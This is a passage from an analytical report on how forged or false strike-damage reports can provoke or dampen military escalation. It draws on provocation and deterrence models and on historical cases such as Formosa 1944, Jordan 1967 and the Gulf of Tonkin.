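Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender able to commit itself in advance should generally threaten more retaliation than it would choose after the event, though not after every signal. All the attackers then attack less. In their example, a strong signal follows half of attacks and a sixth of quiet periods, while a weak signal follows a third of each. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. With one, its best policy is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one.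 The weak signal is equally likely whether or not anyone attacked, so retaliating after it deters nobody. By the same reasoning, a government might do well to announce that it will respond firmly to confirmed strikes and not at all to pictures alone.

### Choosing the false alarm rate

Baliga and colleagues treat the false alarm rate as fixed, but a forger can raise it on purpose. In an example with invented numbers, the best rate for the forger depends on what the forger wants.

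Suppose that in any crisis there is a 10% chance that a neighbour has struck a remote base, and that a picture of the damage appears after 80% of real strikes. The government can't reach the base, and it retaliates if it is at least 75% sure of a strike. If false pictures appear in only 1% of the crises without a strike, a picture makes the government 90% sure, so it retaliates. A forger can raise that rate to almost 3% before the government stops retaliating. At a rate of 20%, a picture leaves the government only 31% sure.

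A forger who wants to start a war should post few fakes, because people dismiss even true pictures when fakes are common. For the same reason, a forger who wants to get away with a real strike should post as many as possible. (The gain from having true evidence dismissed as fake is called the liar's dividend.) If the false alarm rate is 20%, a picture alone no longer justifies retaliation unless the neighbour strikes in more than 43% of crises.

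This assumes that the government knows the forgery rate. If it still thinks the rate is 1% when it has risen to 20%, it will retaliate after every picture, and in 18% of all crises it will hit a neighbour that did nothing. The risk of mistaken retaliation is therefore greatest while forgery is spreading faster than governments realise. Once they know the true rate, the bigger danger is that real attacks go unpunished.

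Forgers also interfere with each other. People who post fakes as a joke or to attract an audience make fakes more common without caring how this affects other forgers, and a serious provocateur may then find that people no longer believe pictures.

### How a provocateur can succeed

A provocateur is a third party that gains from conflict between two others and sends messages to bring it about. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows that such messages can cause conflict even if they are costless and everyone knows what the provocateur wants. Its real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

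In their model, the leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action at the same time. A leader's payoffs are as follows.

| Leader's choice | Other side is hawkish | Other side is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | μ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's cost of acting hawkishly, which only that leader knows. The gain from being hawkish against a dovish opponent is μ, and d is the loss from being dovish against a hawkish one. In an earlier article, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), Baliga and Sjöström say that d represents fear and μ represents greed. If the other side is hawkish with probability p, a leader gains

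μ − c + (d − μ)p

by choosing hawkish over dovish. When d is larger than μ, this rises with p, so each side's hawkishness makes the other more hawkish. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When d is smaller than μ, hawkishness makes the other side back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

If μ = 2, d = 6, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, leaders with costs below 2 are always hawkish and those with costs above 6 are always dovish. Leaders in between decide based on what they expect the other side to do. With no third party, a leader is hawkish if their cost is below 3.3, which happens a third of the time.

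The model then adds a provocateur from country A who knows the cost A's leader faces and wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. The provocateur can provoke publicly or keep quiet.

1. A provocation makes B more hawkish, which the provocateur dislikes. It is worth doing only if it also tips A's leader from dovish to hawkish.
2. The provocateur therefore keeps quiet if A's leader would act the same way regardless, and provokes only if the leader's cost is in a middle range, here between about 3.4 and 4.4.
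3. B's leader understands this and infers from a provocation that A will be hawkish. B will then be hawkish too unless its leader's cost is above 6, so the probability is 60%.
4. A's leader expects this. If their cost is 4, the gain from being hawkish is now 2 − 4 + 4 × 0.6 = 0.4. Had the provocateur kept quiet, it would have been about −0.6. A becomes hawkish, as B predicted.

Nobody in this model holds a false belief. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their costs, and even the provocateur's silence does some harm. B can infer from it that A's leader is not one of the middling leaders who would otherwise have been dovish, so B has slightly more reason to fear that A's leader is a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. In the example, the provocateur's presence raises the chance that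 both sides are hawkish from 11% to 18%.

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorists win only if their targets respond as the terrorists want, which suggests that the two leaders could ignore the provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström reply that neither leader can gain by being the only one to ignore a provocation, since the other will react to it. The model also has a peaceful equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so it shows only that provocation can work. But that equilibrium disappears if B's leader gains enough popularity from responding harshly and some further technical conditions hold.

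### When toughness makes the other side back down

If the two numbers are swapped, so that μ is 6 and d is 2, a leader with a cost of 4 gains 2 − 4p by being hawkish. This leader is therefore hawkish if B probably won't be and backs down if B probably will. A provocation that made B 60% likely to be hawkish would make this leader dovish, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. The provocateur therefore always sends whichever message makes B least likely to be hawkish, and because that message never varies, nobody learns anything from it.

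In this case, a pacifist can influence events by holding a peace rally when A's leader is wavering. The rally reveals that A will back down, which makes B more hawkish and so gives A's leader a reason to back down. Baliga and Sjöström can't say whether this is good for peace overall, because it calms A and emboldens B.

It is often hard to tell which case applies. Baliga and Sjöström mention the First World War as an example of a spiral of fear, and the Second as a case where a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler. They also cite studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect or possibly deterred Palestinian violence. If the two sides of one conflict can react so differently, a forger can't easily predict what a fake will do. The provocateur's strategy still works if there is a small chance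 that B will back down, but fails if that chance is large.

Leaders can also provoke each other without a third party. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis, 2025) models a hawkish leader whose citizens prefer a hawk in office if conflict is coming. The leader wins over those citizens by provoking the enemy into mobilising first, and the enemy gains by being prepared. One of the paper's historical examples is the Ems Dispatch, the telegram that Bismarck edited to provoke France in 1870. A government could use a forged strike image in much the same way.

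### Provocation in the laboratory

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested the model on 200 people at a university in Mexico City. Pairs of players chose between a hawkish and a dovish action, which the instructions called A and B. If both were dovish, each earned 95 points. A dovish player facing a hawkish one earned 10. A hawkish player earned 95 points against a hawk or 105 against a dove, minus a private cost drawn at random between 0 and 95. Hawkishness was therefore a strategic complement, meaning that a player gained more by choosing it when the other player was also hawkish, and provocation in the model depends on this condition.

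In the first half of the experiment, 101 people played with no third party, 53 played in groups with a provocateur and 46 in groups with a peacemaker. They played 12 paid rounds with changing partners and roles. The third party saw the first player's cost and publicly sent the message "A" or "B", and everyone knew what the third party stood to gain. The provocateur earned most if the first player was hawkish and the second dovish, and the peacemaker earned most if both were dovish.

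Evdokimov and Garfagnini found that players were hawkish 36.4% of the time with no third party. A provocateur made no significant difference on average (33.8%). A peacemaker roughly halved the rate, to 18.5%, although in theory a peacemaker should have no effect.

The provocateurs did not follow the strategy in the model either. They sent hawkish messages 49.5% of the time, although the theory predicted about 11%, and their messages had no clear relation to the first player's cost. Players still reacted to the messages. The following figures adjust for players' own costs.

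| Third party | Message | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% |
| Provocateur | Hawkish | 46% |
| Provocateur | Dovish | 23% |
| Peacemaker | Hawkish | 57% |
| Peacemaker | Dovish | 15% |

Peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages, so the 57% is a rough figure. Provocateurs had so little effect on average because half of their messages were dovish, and these calmed people about as much as the hawkish ones stirred them up.

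Evdokimov and Garfagnini think that the messages worked as focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If a public message draws attention to one action, each player may expect the other to choose it and so choose it too. If that is right, a provocateur needs an audience but no inside knowledge, which makes provocation easier than in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But experience may weaken the effect. Among people who had already played 13 rounds with no third party, the gap between the responses to a provocateur's two messages shrank from 23 points to 12, and a peacemaker's messages no longer made any difference. Students playing for pesos are also poor stand-ins for cabinets deciding on air strikes, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to public messages than of how often leaders would react the same way.

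### Why spread a claim that others will debunk?

Fact-checkers expose many wartime fakes, and a state caught spreading them can lose credibility. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *The Strategic Logic of Digital Disinformation*, use a formal model to explain why states spread them anyway. They find that spreading fakes can be rational for a state that weighs the damage to its reputation differently from other states. It can also be rational if the state believes that its adversary will fail to debunk the claim, or that the correction will reach too few people to harm the state.

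One rough way to combine these conditions is to multiply the chance of exposure by the share of the audience that hears about it and by the value the state puts on its reputation. If exposure is 90% likely but only a fifth of the audience will hear of it, the state's expected loss is 18% of that value. If the state expects to gain more than that from the fake, it will go ahead even though it expects fact-checkers to expose it.

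Forgers of strike images have another advantage, because the images may only need to be believed until the next military decision. A correction two days later may damage the forger's reputation, but it can't reverse a missile strike launched in the meantime.

Unver and Ertan argue that a state can deter such campaigns if it shows beforehand that it can debunk false claims and shame those responsible, and if it can win over international audiences. They consider a country's best defences to be its fact-checkers and its existing reputation in the international media. Deterrence is harder for a government that could refute a fake only by publishing photographs of its own base, because the forger may doubt that it would do so.

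### Which assumptions fit a forged strike image

A strike image on social media is easy to send and publicly visible to both sides, as a provocateur's message has to be. Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism also works without deceiving anyone, so fact-checking an image may not be enough to prevent escalation. Suppose a forged video shows A's missiles destroying a barracks in B. B's government knows that the barracks is intact, but it may still go on alert if it thinks A believes the video and is preparing for B to retaliate. To ease the tension, both governments have to know that the video is fake, and each has to know that the other knows.

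The assumption that the provocateur knows the mind of A's leader fits forged damage claims less well. A faction inside A's security services might know it, but an anonymous account abroad probably wouldn't. Baliga and Sjöström find that uninformed provocateurs are more likely to gain when tension is already high. When tension is low, they may only make the enemy more hawkish while their own side stays dovish. The model also assumes everyone knows that the message comes from a third party, but it is often hard to tell who made a forged image. Baliga and Sjöström point out that provocateurs have more power when people can't tell their actions from those of a country's leaders.

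The deterrence model of Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky best fits a government that can't check reports for itself. Such a government is more often an ally of the state that was hit than that state itself. Jordan was in that position in 1967, when Egypt sent it a false account of the air war. The model also assumes that an alarm is at least as likely after an attack as without one. That assumption could fail if a government suppresses genuine footage of strikes while forgers keep posting, because pictures might then be no evidence of a strike.

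The models' least realistic assumption is that everyone knows how often false alarms occur. Each leader in the models also decides only once, whereas real leaders can wait for better evidence, contact the other side or cancel an alert.

Uncertainty about who attacked might even keep a war from spreading. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky suggest that if state A retaliates against C for something B did, C may not know who hit it and so may not respond. They offer this as an idea for later research and do not prove it. It seems more plausible for cyberattacks than for missiles, since a state hit by a missile can usually tell where it came from.

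## Historical cases in which false damage reports led to worse decisions

In the models of provocation, leaders know how often false reports occur, but real leaders have had to guess, and in several wars they guessed badly. In October 1944, Japan's naval command sent its fleet after an American force that it wrongly believed its airmen had wrecked. In August 1964, the United States bombed North Vietnam in response to an attack that never took place. Jordan entered the June 1967 war the same morning Egypt told it that the Israeli air attack was failing.

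None of these cases depended on a forged picture. They are still the best evidence of how leaders respond to false damage reports, although historians disagree about how much each report mattered.

### Formosa, October 1944

American carriers began raiding Formosa (now Taiwan) on 12 October 1944, and Japanese aircraft attacked the ships in response. Imperial General Headquarters then announced that its airmen had sunk 12 warships of cruiser size or larger and put another 23 out of action. Japan's Domei news agency claimed that nine American carriers had been sunk or damaged, according to Papers Past's *Halsey's Fleet*, a newspaper report of the time. A second report, Papers Past's *Great American Air Victories*, cites Japanese broadcasts that gave totals ranging from 40 to 52 warships and compared the battle to the defeat of the Russian fleet in 1905.

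In fact only two cruisers had suffered serious damage. Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who commanded the Japanese air forces in the battle, learned this after the war and tried to explain the error in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1952). Most of the claims came from the T (for typhoon) Attack Force, a unit that trained to attack ships at night and in storms. It sent out about 30 planes on each of three nights. The navy estimated that a new pilot needed at least three years of training for this work, but half the force came from the army, whose crews had trained over the sea for only two to six months. Almost none of them could tell one type of ship from another.

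Crews mistook destroyers for cruisers, battleships for carriers, and the flash of American guns for hits. Fukudome thought that several crews had often attacked the same ship and each reported it as a different one, and his staff then added up the claims.

Fukudome knew from studying his airmen's past claims that they exaggerated, so he assumed the real result was about a third of the total they reported. It was less than a tenth, and he hadn't discounted the claims enough for poorly trained crews attacking in the dark. Someone who examines strike images carefully but underestimates how common fakes have become makes much the same mistake. Fukudome's doubts also didn't keep the report from his superiors, because the T Attack Force's commander, Captain Kuno, had radioed it directly to the Combined Fleet and Imperial General Headquarters at the same time as he sent it to Fukudome.

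On the morning of 15 October, Admiral Toyoda, who commanded the Combined Fleet, ordered an all-out pursuit of the supposedly beaten Americans, including by warships anchored in Japan's Inland Sea. The pursuit failed, and on 16 October reconnaissance planes found that the American fleet had suffered little damage. By then Japan had lost 179 aircraft in 761 sorties against the ships, and about 150 more over Formosa and on its airfields. Many of those planes were lost before anyone announced a victory, so the false claims can't have caused all of the losses. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Leyte Gulf* credits the carrier raids with doing much to weaken Japanese air power before the battle later that month.

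A more important decision followed the American landing on Leyte, in the central Philippines, on 20 October. Japan's army had planned to make its main stand on Luzon, further north, but the high command now chose to fight the decisive land battle on Leyte, over the objections of General Yamashita, the commander in the Philippines. Histories of the campaign commonly link this change to the belief that the American carriers were out of action. According to *Battle Experience*, a US Navy report on the battle available on ibiblio, the exaggerated claims had probably made Japan bolder.

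It is less clear that the claims caused the Battle of Leyte Gulf. Japan's Sho-Go plan, drawn up after the loss of the Mariana Islands that summer, called for all available forces to gather wherever the main invasion came. Toyoda alerted his fleet for the defence of the Philippines on 10 October, before the air battle began, and Fukudome describes headquarters' misjudgement as temporary. The fleet would probably have fought for the Philippines whatever the airmen reported. The false victory explains more about the army's move from Luzon to Leyte. The army had to ship in troops under attack from aircraft that its leaders had thought were gone.

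### Jordan, 5 June 1967

Israel opened the Six-Day War with an air strike on Egypt's airfields. According to *The Fall of Jerusalem, 1967*, by a writer who was in the city during the fighting, a coded message from Field Marshal Amer, the head of Egypt's armed forces, had reached Amman by 9 a.m. In it, Amer claimed that Egypt had put 75% of the attacking planes out of action and that its army was counter-attacking in Sinai. He ordered Abdul-Moneim Riad, the Egyptian general commanding the Jordanian front, to open an offensive from Jordan.

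The historian Ronen Yitzhak notes that Egyptian media also spread a larger version of the claim, citing 75% of Israel's entire air force rather than 75% of the planes that had attacked. In reality, the first Israeli wave had destroyed more than 189 Egyptian aircraft on the ground.

Amer may not have known the extent of the damage when he sent the message, and President Nasser did not learn it until late that afternoon. So it is hard to say whether Cairo deceived its ally or passed on the kind of false good news that frightened officers give their superiors.

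Jordan knew that an attack was coming. Mutawi (2009) recounts in *The war* that the Jordanians had warned Egypt three times to expect a surprise strike on its airfields. At 7 a.m. on 5 June, their radar station at Ajloun picked up intense air activity over Israel. Riad passed the news to Cairo, but the high command never received it. After the strike, the Jordanians could not see for themselves what had happened on Egyptian runways and depended on Egypt to tell them.

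In Jerusalem, Hazim Khalidi, a former British officer who was helping the Jordanian governor, noticed that King Hussein had sounded depressed on the telephone and suggested that the good news from Cairo might be untrue. The governor replied that Khalidi always exaggerated dangers.

That morning Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, promised Hussein through the UN's truce observers that Israel would take no action against Jordan unless Jordan attacked first, according to the text of the message in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Six-Day War*. At 11:30 Jordanian artillery opened fire in Jerusalem, and by 13:30 Jordanian troops had seized Government House, the UN headquarters in the city. An Israeli counter-attack drove them out within hours, and the Jordanian commander counted 139 of his 400 men dead or missing. Jordan's air force made one brief raid before Israeli planes caught it refuelling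 on the ground. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel* records that by 6 June Hussein was asking the British, French, American and Soviet ambassadors to arrange a ceasefire. Jordan lost East Jerusalem and the whole of the West Bank.

It is doubtful that the false report caused this, because Jordan had committed itself six days earlier. On 30 May Hussein flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact that put his army under Egyptian command, as the historian Ami Gluska explains. Amer's message therefore contained an order as well as a claim, and Hussein had already agreed that Egyptians could give such orders. Louis and Shlaim (2012), in *Jordan*, call the country a "reluctant belligerent" and trace the pact to an earlier Israeli attack that convinced Hussein, wrongly, that Israel had designs on his country.

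Hussein also faced pressure at home. His brother, Prince Hassan, told David Makovsky that the public's growing identification with Nasser had profoundly shaped Jordan's decisions. According to the Washington Institute, Hussein could not abandon Egypt for fear of losing his throne and perhaps his life. The New York Review of Books reports that Hussein similarly told the historian Avi Shlaim years later that staying out of the fighting would have led to civil war.

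Zaid Ibn Shaker, who later became Jordan's prime minister, took the opposite view in his memoirs. The Jerusalem Post's *Memoirs of Jordanian official reveal unpublished details about Six Day War* quotes him as writing that Hussein's decision rested on false Egyptian information, including the supposed destruction of three-quarters of Israel's air force. Both explanations are convenient for the king, because either he had no choice or an ally tricked him.

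The pact and the public mood better explain why Jordan fought at all, but the false report may explain more about how it fought. If Hussein had known that Egypt had lost its air force, he might have ordered some token shelling and left Government House alone, and Eshkol's message gave him a reason to go no further. This is only a guess, but it fits his request for a ceasefire within about a day.

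### The charge against Britain and the United States

On 6 June Egypt issued a second false report, about who had carried out the strike. Radio Cairo announced that American and British carriers were providing air cover for Israel. Radio Amman, citing Jordanian radar, reported three carriers off the coast near Tel Aviv. According to *The Lie That Won't Die* (Podeh, 2004), Israel recorded a telephone call that day in which Nasser asked Hussein whether they should accuse the United States alone or Britain as well, and Hussein chose both.

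Five Arab governments followed Egypt in breaking off relations with the two countries. Arab oil producers either embargoed them or stopped exporting altogether, and Nasser closed the Suez Canal. Podeh cites the historian Michael Oren's view that Egypt wanted to bring the Soviet Union directly into the war. If Oren is right, Egypt deliberately tried to widen the war with an invented report, but failed to persuade the Soviet Union, the country that could have widened it most. In the first days of the war, the Soviet foreign ministry told Arab ambassadors that the story had no foundation, even as Soviet media kept quoting it.

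The public was much more willing to believe the story. It explained a humiliating defeat, and Britain had conspired with Israel against Egypt in 1956. In *The June War*, the American diplomat Richard Parker recalls an Egyptian official telling him on the morning of 6 June that Israel could not have done such damage without help. British and American denials, a British finding that no Arab radar could have detected British aircraft, and Israel's release of the recorded call changed few minds.

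Historians still disagree about whether Nasser believed the charge. He withdrew it in March 1968 and implied that he had received bad information. His confidant Muhammad Heikal blamed military commanders who wanted an excuse, and later maintained that Nasser had been sincere. That claim is hard to accept in full because Nasser was asking whom to accuse in the recorded call, but he could have chosen his wording carefully and still believed the substance of the charge.

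### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in daylight on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. Over about three hours, their crews reported more than 20 torpedo attacks and fired 372 shells at what they took for enemy boats, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008).

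There were no enemy boats. The night was stormy, some of the ships' radar had broken down, and sonar operators on the *Maddox* were probably hearing their own ship's propellers. Commander James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who circled overhead for more than 90 minutes, saw only black water and American gunfire. Prados (2004) notes in *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* that the Navy claimed two boats sunk but never found any wreckage or bodies.

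The reported attack on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 4, 1964, was a false alarm, but a report of damage helped lead to an American air strike. At 1:27 p.m. Washington time, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, sent a message doubting most of the contacts and suggesting a "complete evaluation before any further action", though he later added that he was sure the original ambush was real. At about 4 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked Admiral Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp admitted a slight possibility and advised waiting for something definite.

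An intercepted North Vietnamese message arrived in which the sender claimed to have shot down two planes and admitted to some losses. A listening post in the Philippines translated the losses as two "comrades". Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, issued a version with two boats instead. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, argues that no reasonable translator could confuse the two Vietnamese words. Sharp found the reported loss of two boats convincing. He told the Joint Staff that the message "pins it down better than anything so far", and McNamara let the strike go ahead.

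The intercepted message was genuine, but it almost certainly described the fight of 2 August, when American jets attacked North Vietnamese boats. On 4 August there were no boats beneath the American planes to shoot at them. Washington therefore mistook a real report of an earlier fight for news of a new one, as viewers do with recycled footage.

Officials in Washington were ready to believe the first report of fighting because they had already been warned of an attack. Earlier that day, Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam had based the warning on a message that staff at the post in the Philippines read as refuelling instructions. At 9:43 a.m., about an hour before he passed on the first report of fighting, McNamara told President Johnson that a ship was allegedly going to come under attack that night. The Marines later reported that the boats couldn't start their engines and needed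 a tow. NSA analysts then suggested that unidentified boats from another base had carried out the attack, but Hanyok found no evidence for this.

American aircraft destroyed an oil depot and hit 33 North Vietnamese vessels. North Vietnam shot down two of the planes, killing one pilot and capturing the other. Within days Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, with two votes against, which gave Johnson the authority he used to fight the Vietnam War.

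Almost all historians now accept that there was no second attack, but the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident* describes a theory, held by a retired rear admiral and members of the *Turner Joy*'s crew, that it did happen and that Chinese boats may have carried it out.

The more serious argument is about honesty, and much of it has taken place inside the NSA. The agency's classified 1995 history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, concludes that there was "no dissembling in the White House". Johnson trusted intercepts and was sure he was right, while the analyst who studied the traffic came to think the whole thing was a mistake. Hanyok, an NSA historian, judged the agency more harshly in a classified 2001 article. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), he found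 that NSA officials had left out most of the reports that pointed to no attack, and that senior White House and Pentagon officials didn't know this.

NSA's policy director, Louis Giles, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack had occurred, but denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the retaliation rested mainly on the destroyers' own reports, and quoted McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok found in the transcript that a friendly senator had said those words and McNamara had agreed. Moments earlier, McNamara had called the intercepts one of the major factors. Hanyok thinks NSA staff most likely fitted the evidence to the story deliberately, though he admits he has no conclusive proof.

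The U.S. Naval Institute article blames McNamara instead, accusing him of deliberately distorting the evidence. Its best evidence is that McNamara told Congress the Navy knew nothing of South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast, although he had told Johnson privately that the raids had a bearing on the attack of 2 August. This shows that he misled Congress about what had provoked North Vietnam, but not that he knew on 4 August that the second attack was imaginary. His questions to Sharp that afternoon suggest that he did not know.

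A correct report probably would not have kept the United States out of the war. Officials had drafted the resolution by June and had a list of 94 targets in North Vietnam ready. The NSA's 1995 history concludes that if the incident of 4 August had not occurred, "something else would have". Better information would probably still have delayed the bombing, which would have left time for minds or circumstances to change.

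### Kosovo in 1999 and Fordow in 2025

The Kosovo air war fits this group less well. NATO claimed to have destroyed more than 120 tanks, which was about 30% more than its own team later found had been hit and more than four times the number the team found destroyed. The 30% overcount is modest compared with the error at Formosa, where Japan claimed to have sunk or disabled 35 large ships but had seriously damaged two.

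Serbia deliberately caused some of this error with decoys, a manual way of forging strike damage that fooled professionals with good cameras. A pilot who bombed a decoy came home with real footage of a direct hit on something that looked like a tank.

But it's hard to name a decision that the inflated count made worse. NATO probably wasted bombs on plywood decoys, but it did not stop early in the belief that it had broken the Serbian army, and it did not launch a ground invasion because of the figures. Scholars still argue about why the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave way in June 1999. They usually discuss the bombing of Serbia's infrastructure, the loss of Russian support and the prospect of an invasion, and give the number of wrecked tanks little weight.

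Better cameras have not ended such disagreements. In June 2025, American bombers struck Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and two other nuclear sites. Satellite photographs showed where the bombs entered but not the condition of the halls below. American intelligence officials disagreed over whether the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by months or years.

The dispute over the damage at Fordow arose without any forged evidence, and it shows how much room genuine evidence leaves for leaders to pick the estimate that suits them. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026, but it is too early to say whether a misjudgement about Fordow contributed, because the relevant records are still secret.

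### Where the errors came from

| Case | False belief | Source of the error | What leaders did | Other reasons they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa, 1944 | The US carrier fleet was crippled | Japan's own airmen and staff | Ordered a pursuit, then moved the main land battle to Leyte | A standing plan to fight for the Philippines |
| Jordan, 1967 | Most of the attacking Israeli planes were lost | Egypt, an ally | Attacked in Jerusalem | The defence pact and public support for Nasser |
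| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | North Vietnam had attacked a second time | America's own crews and analysts | Bombed North Vietnam | Existing plans to expand the war |
| Kosovo, 1999 | NATO had destroyed over 120 tanks | NATO's own pilots, partly misled by Serbian decoys | Kept bombing | Milosevic had not yet conceded |

No leader in these cases escalated because of an enemy's forgery. The Serbian decoys come closest, and they were meant to protect tanks by drawing bombs elsewhere. A state at war seldom wants its opponent to hit harder, so it has more reason to fake damage to its own forces, which will satisfy the opponent, than damage to the opponent's forces, which will provoke it.

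Egypt had the opposite incentive because it was losing and needed others to join in, and Jordan had every reason to take its messages seriously. On this evidence, a desperate ally is a more plausible source of provocation than an enemy. Three weeks before the war, the Soviet Union had similarly given Egypt a false warning that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Karsh (2017), in *An Inevitable Conflict*, describes how this warning set off the crisis, though he argues that another war between Israel and the Arab states was coming anyway.

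The false reports that did the most harm came through official channels, from people whose job was to know what had happened. A stranger's picture on social media lacks that authority, but it might gain some if an allied intelligence service passed it on, or if it seemed to confirm what a government's own pilots had already claimed. Toyoda would have needed little persuading to believe a photograph of a burning carrier, because it would have matched his pilots' claims.

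In 1944, 1964 and 1967, leaders also acted before the correction could reach them. Fukudome's reconnaissance planes found the American fleet in good order a day after Toyoda ordered the pursuit. Jordan's guns opened fire two and a half hours after Amer's message. Johnson announced the air strike on the night of the reported Tonkin attack, but NSA analysts needed several days to work out that the intercepts described an earlier fight. Herrick's advice to wait for a full evaluation was sound, and following it would have done the United States very little harm, because the two destroyers were undamaged.

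All these leaders had other reasons for their decisions, and the false reports mostly hastened a decision or made it more ambitious. This is roughly what the theory of mutual optimism would predict, since a false report of success matters most to a government already inclined to fight. These cases therefore can't show that a false report would push a reluctant government into war. Jordan's was the only reluctant government among them, and it had signed away control of its army.

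### What the historical record leaves out

These cases are famous because something went wrong. Historians rarely write about false reports that officers caught quickly, so the record makes such reports look more dangerous than they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments receive 100 false reports of damage. Their staffs catch 90, and leaders believe the other ten. Eight of those ten change no decision, and two lead to disaster. If historians write only about those two, their readers would conclude that false reports usually end badly, even though 98 of the 100 did no harm.

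Some traces of the missing cases survive. On 18 September 1964, six weeks after the Tonkin strike, two American destroyers in the same waters reported another night attack. Hanyok mentions that the NSA compiled a chronology of that incident too. The destroyers had much the same equipment as the *Maddox* and expected the same enemy. But Johnson was warier of their crews' reports this time and did not retaliate, and few people now remember the incident.

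According to the US Navy report in ibiblio's collection, the Formosa announcement was the fifth or sixth time Japan had claimed to have reduced American naval strength to almost nothing. Some of the earlier claims may also have harmed Japan, but historians don't generally blame them for a decision as large as the one at Leyte.

The bias can also run the other way, because historians can only study false reports that somebody eventually exposed. Fukudome learned the truth because Japan lost and the Americans told him. The Tonkin documents came out 41 years after the event, and according to the National Security Archive, senior NSA officials had tried to block their release. If an enemy's forgery did push a government into escalating, the forger would have no reason to admit it and the government would be embarrassed to, so historians would probably attribute the decision to something else.

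So the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that forgery can't have this effect, especially because convincing forgeries used to be difficult to make. Serbia had to build physical decoy tanks. Egypt could give Jordan only its word that Israeli jets had been destroyed, because it had no way to fake a satellite photograph of them burning.

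## Historical cases in which false or vague damage claims helped states stop

False damage reports encouraged leaders to fight on or join in at Formosa and in Jordan, but other doubtful reports have given governments a way to stop. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and called the attack "devastating and powerful". Iran had warned the United States beforehand, and the attack killed nobody. President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day.

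Four earlier crises also ended with at least one side giving a doubtful account of a strike, but it is harder to show that the account helped end them.

### How a false account can end an exchange

A government that strikes back has to hit hard enough to satisfy its own citizens without doing so much damage that the opponent retaliates again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its citizens want at least 20 enemy soldiers dead and that the opponent will retaliate if it loses more than five. No actual death toll can satisfy both. But if the government kills nobody and says it killed 80, its citizens may be content, while the opponent knows that it lost no soldiers and has no deaths to avenge.

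The side that was hit can use false accounts too. A government that has lost ten soldiers might admit to two, so that its citizens don't demand revenge. Another might invent military deaths, so that the attacker thinks it has retaliated enough.

In the bargaining models, an attacker that overrates its success demands more and fights longer. A government making a face-saving claim usually knows or suspects that the claim is false, so its demands need not rise, though they might if it came to believe the claim.

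### Why a rival might keep quiet

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has studied why enemies sometimes help each other hide things, first in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and then in a 2018 book, *Secret Wars*. The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fight in the air war over Korea. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government chose not to tell the public.

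In an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson gives two reasons why states keep quiet about a rival's secrets even when they might gain by exposing them. If citizens learn that an enemy has crossed a line, they may demand retaliation, and leaders may lose control of the war. Staying quiet also suggests to the enemy's leaders that a state wants to keep the war limited, while exposing them suggests that it doesn't much care. Carson compares limited war to a theatre in which citizens see only the front of the stage, while the rival governments also see what happens behind it. In a review of Carson's book, Shulsky (2019) adds that this secrecy leaves both governments room to manoeuvre, because neither public is demanding victory at any cost.

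Official silence can be useful even after the facts become public. Carson calls such cases open secrets, and his examples include American support for the Afghan resistance in the 1980s, which the press covered widely. By refusing to confirm what everyone knows, a government still shows the other side that it wants to keep the war limited.

Carson tested the theory on 16 interventions in four wars, and it correctly explained 12. The reviewers in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) admired the book but raised doubts. John Schuessler asked why hawks would have so much influence at home if a larger war would be a disaster for everyone. He suspected that the great powers kept these wars secret because they could tolerate losing them, in which case the theory would not apply to a war over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks pointed out that a leader who responds in secret may look weak to voters.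 Carson accepted that this was a drawback.

A face-saving claim avoids the problem Weeks raised, because a leader who boasts about a strike looks strong. But applying Carson's theory to such claims extends it beyond the long covert campaigns he wrote about, since missile strikes on an air base are public and only the damage is in doubt. In both situations, the two governments may know something their citizens don't, and both may be better off not telling them.

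### Syria, April 2018

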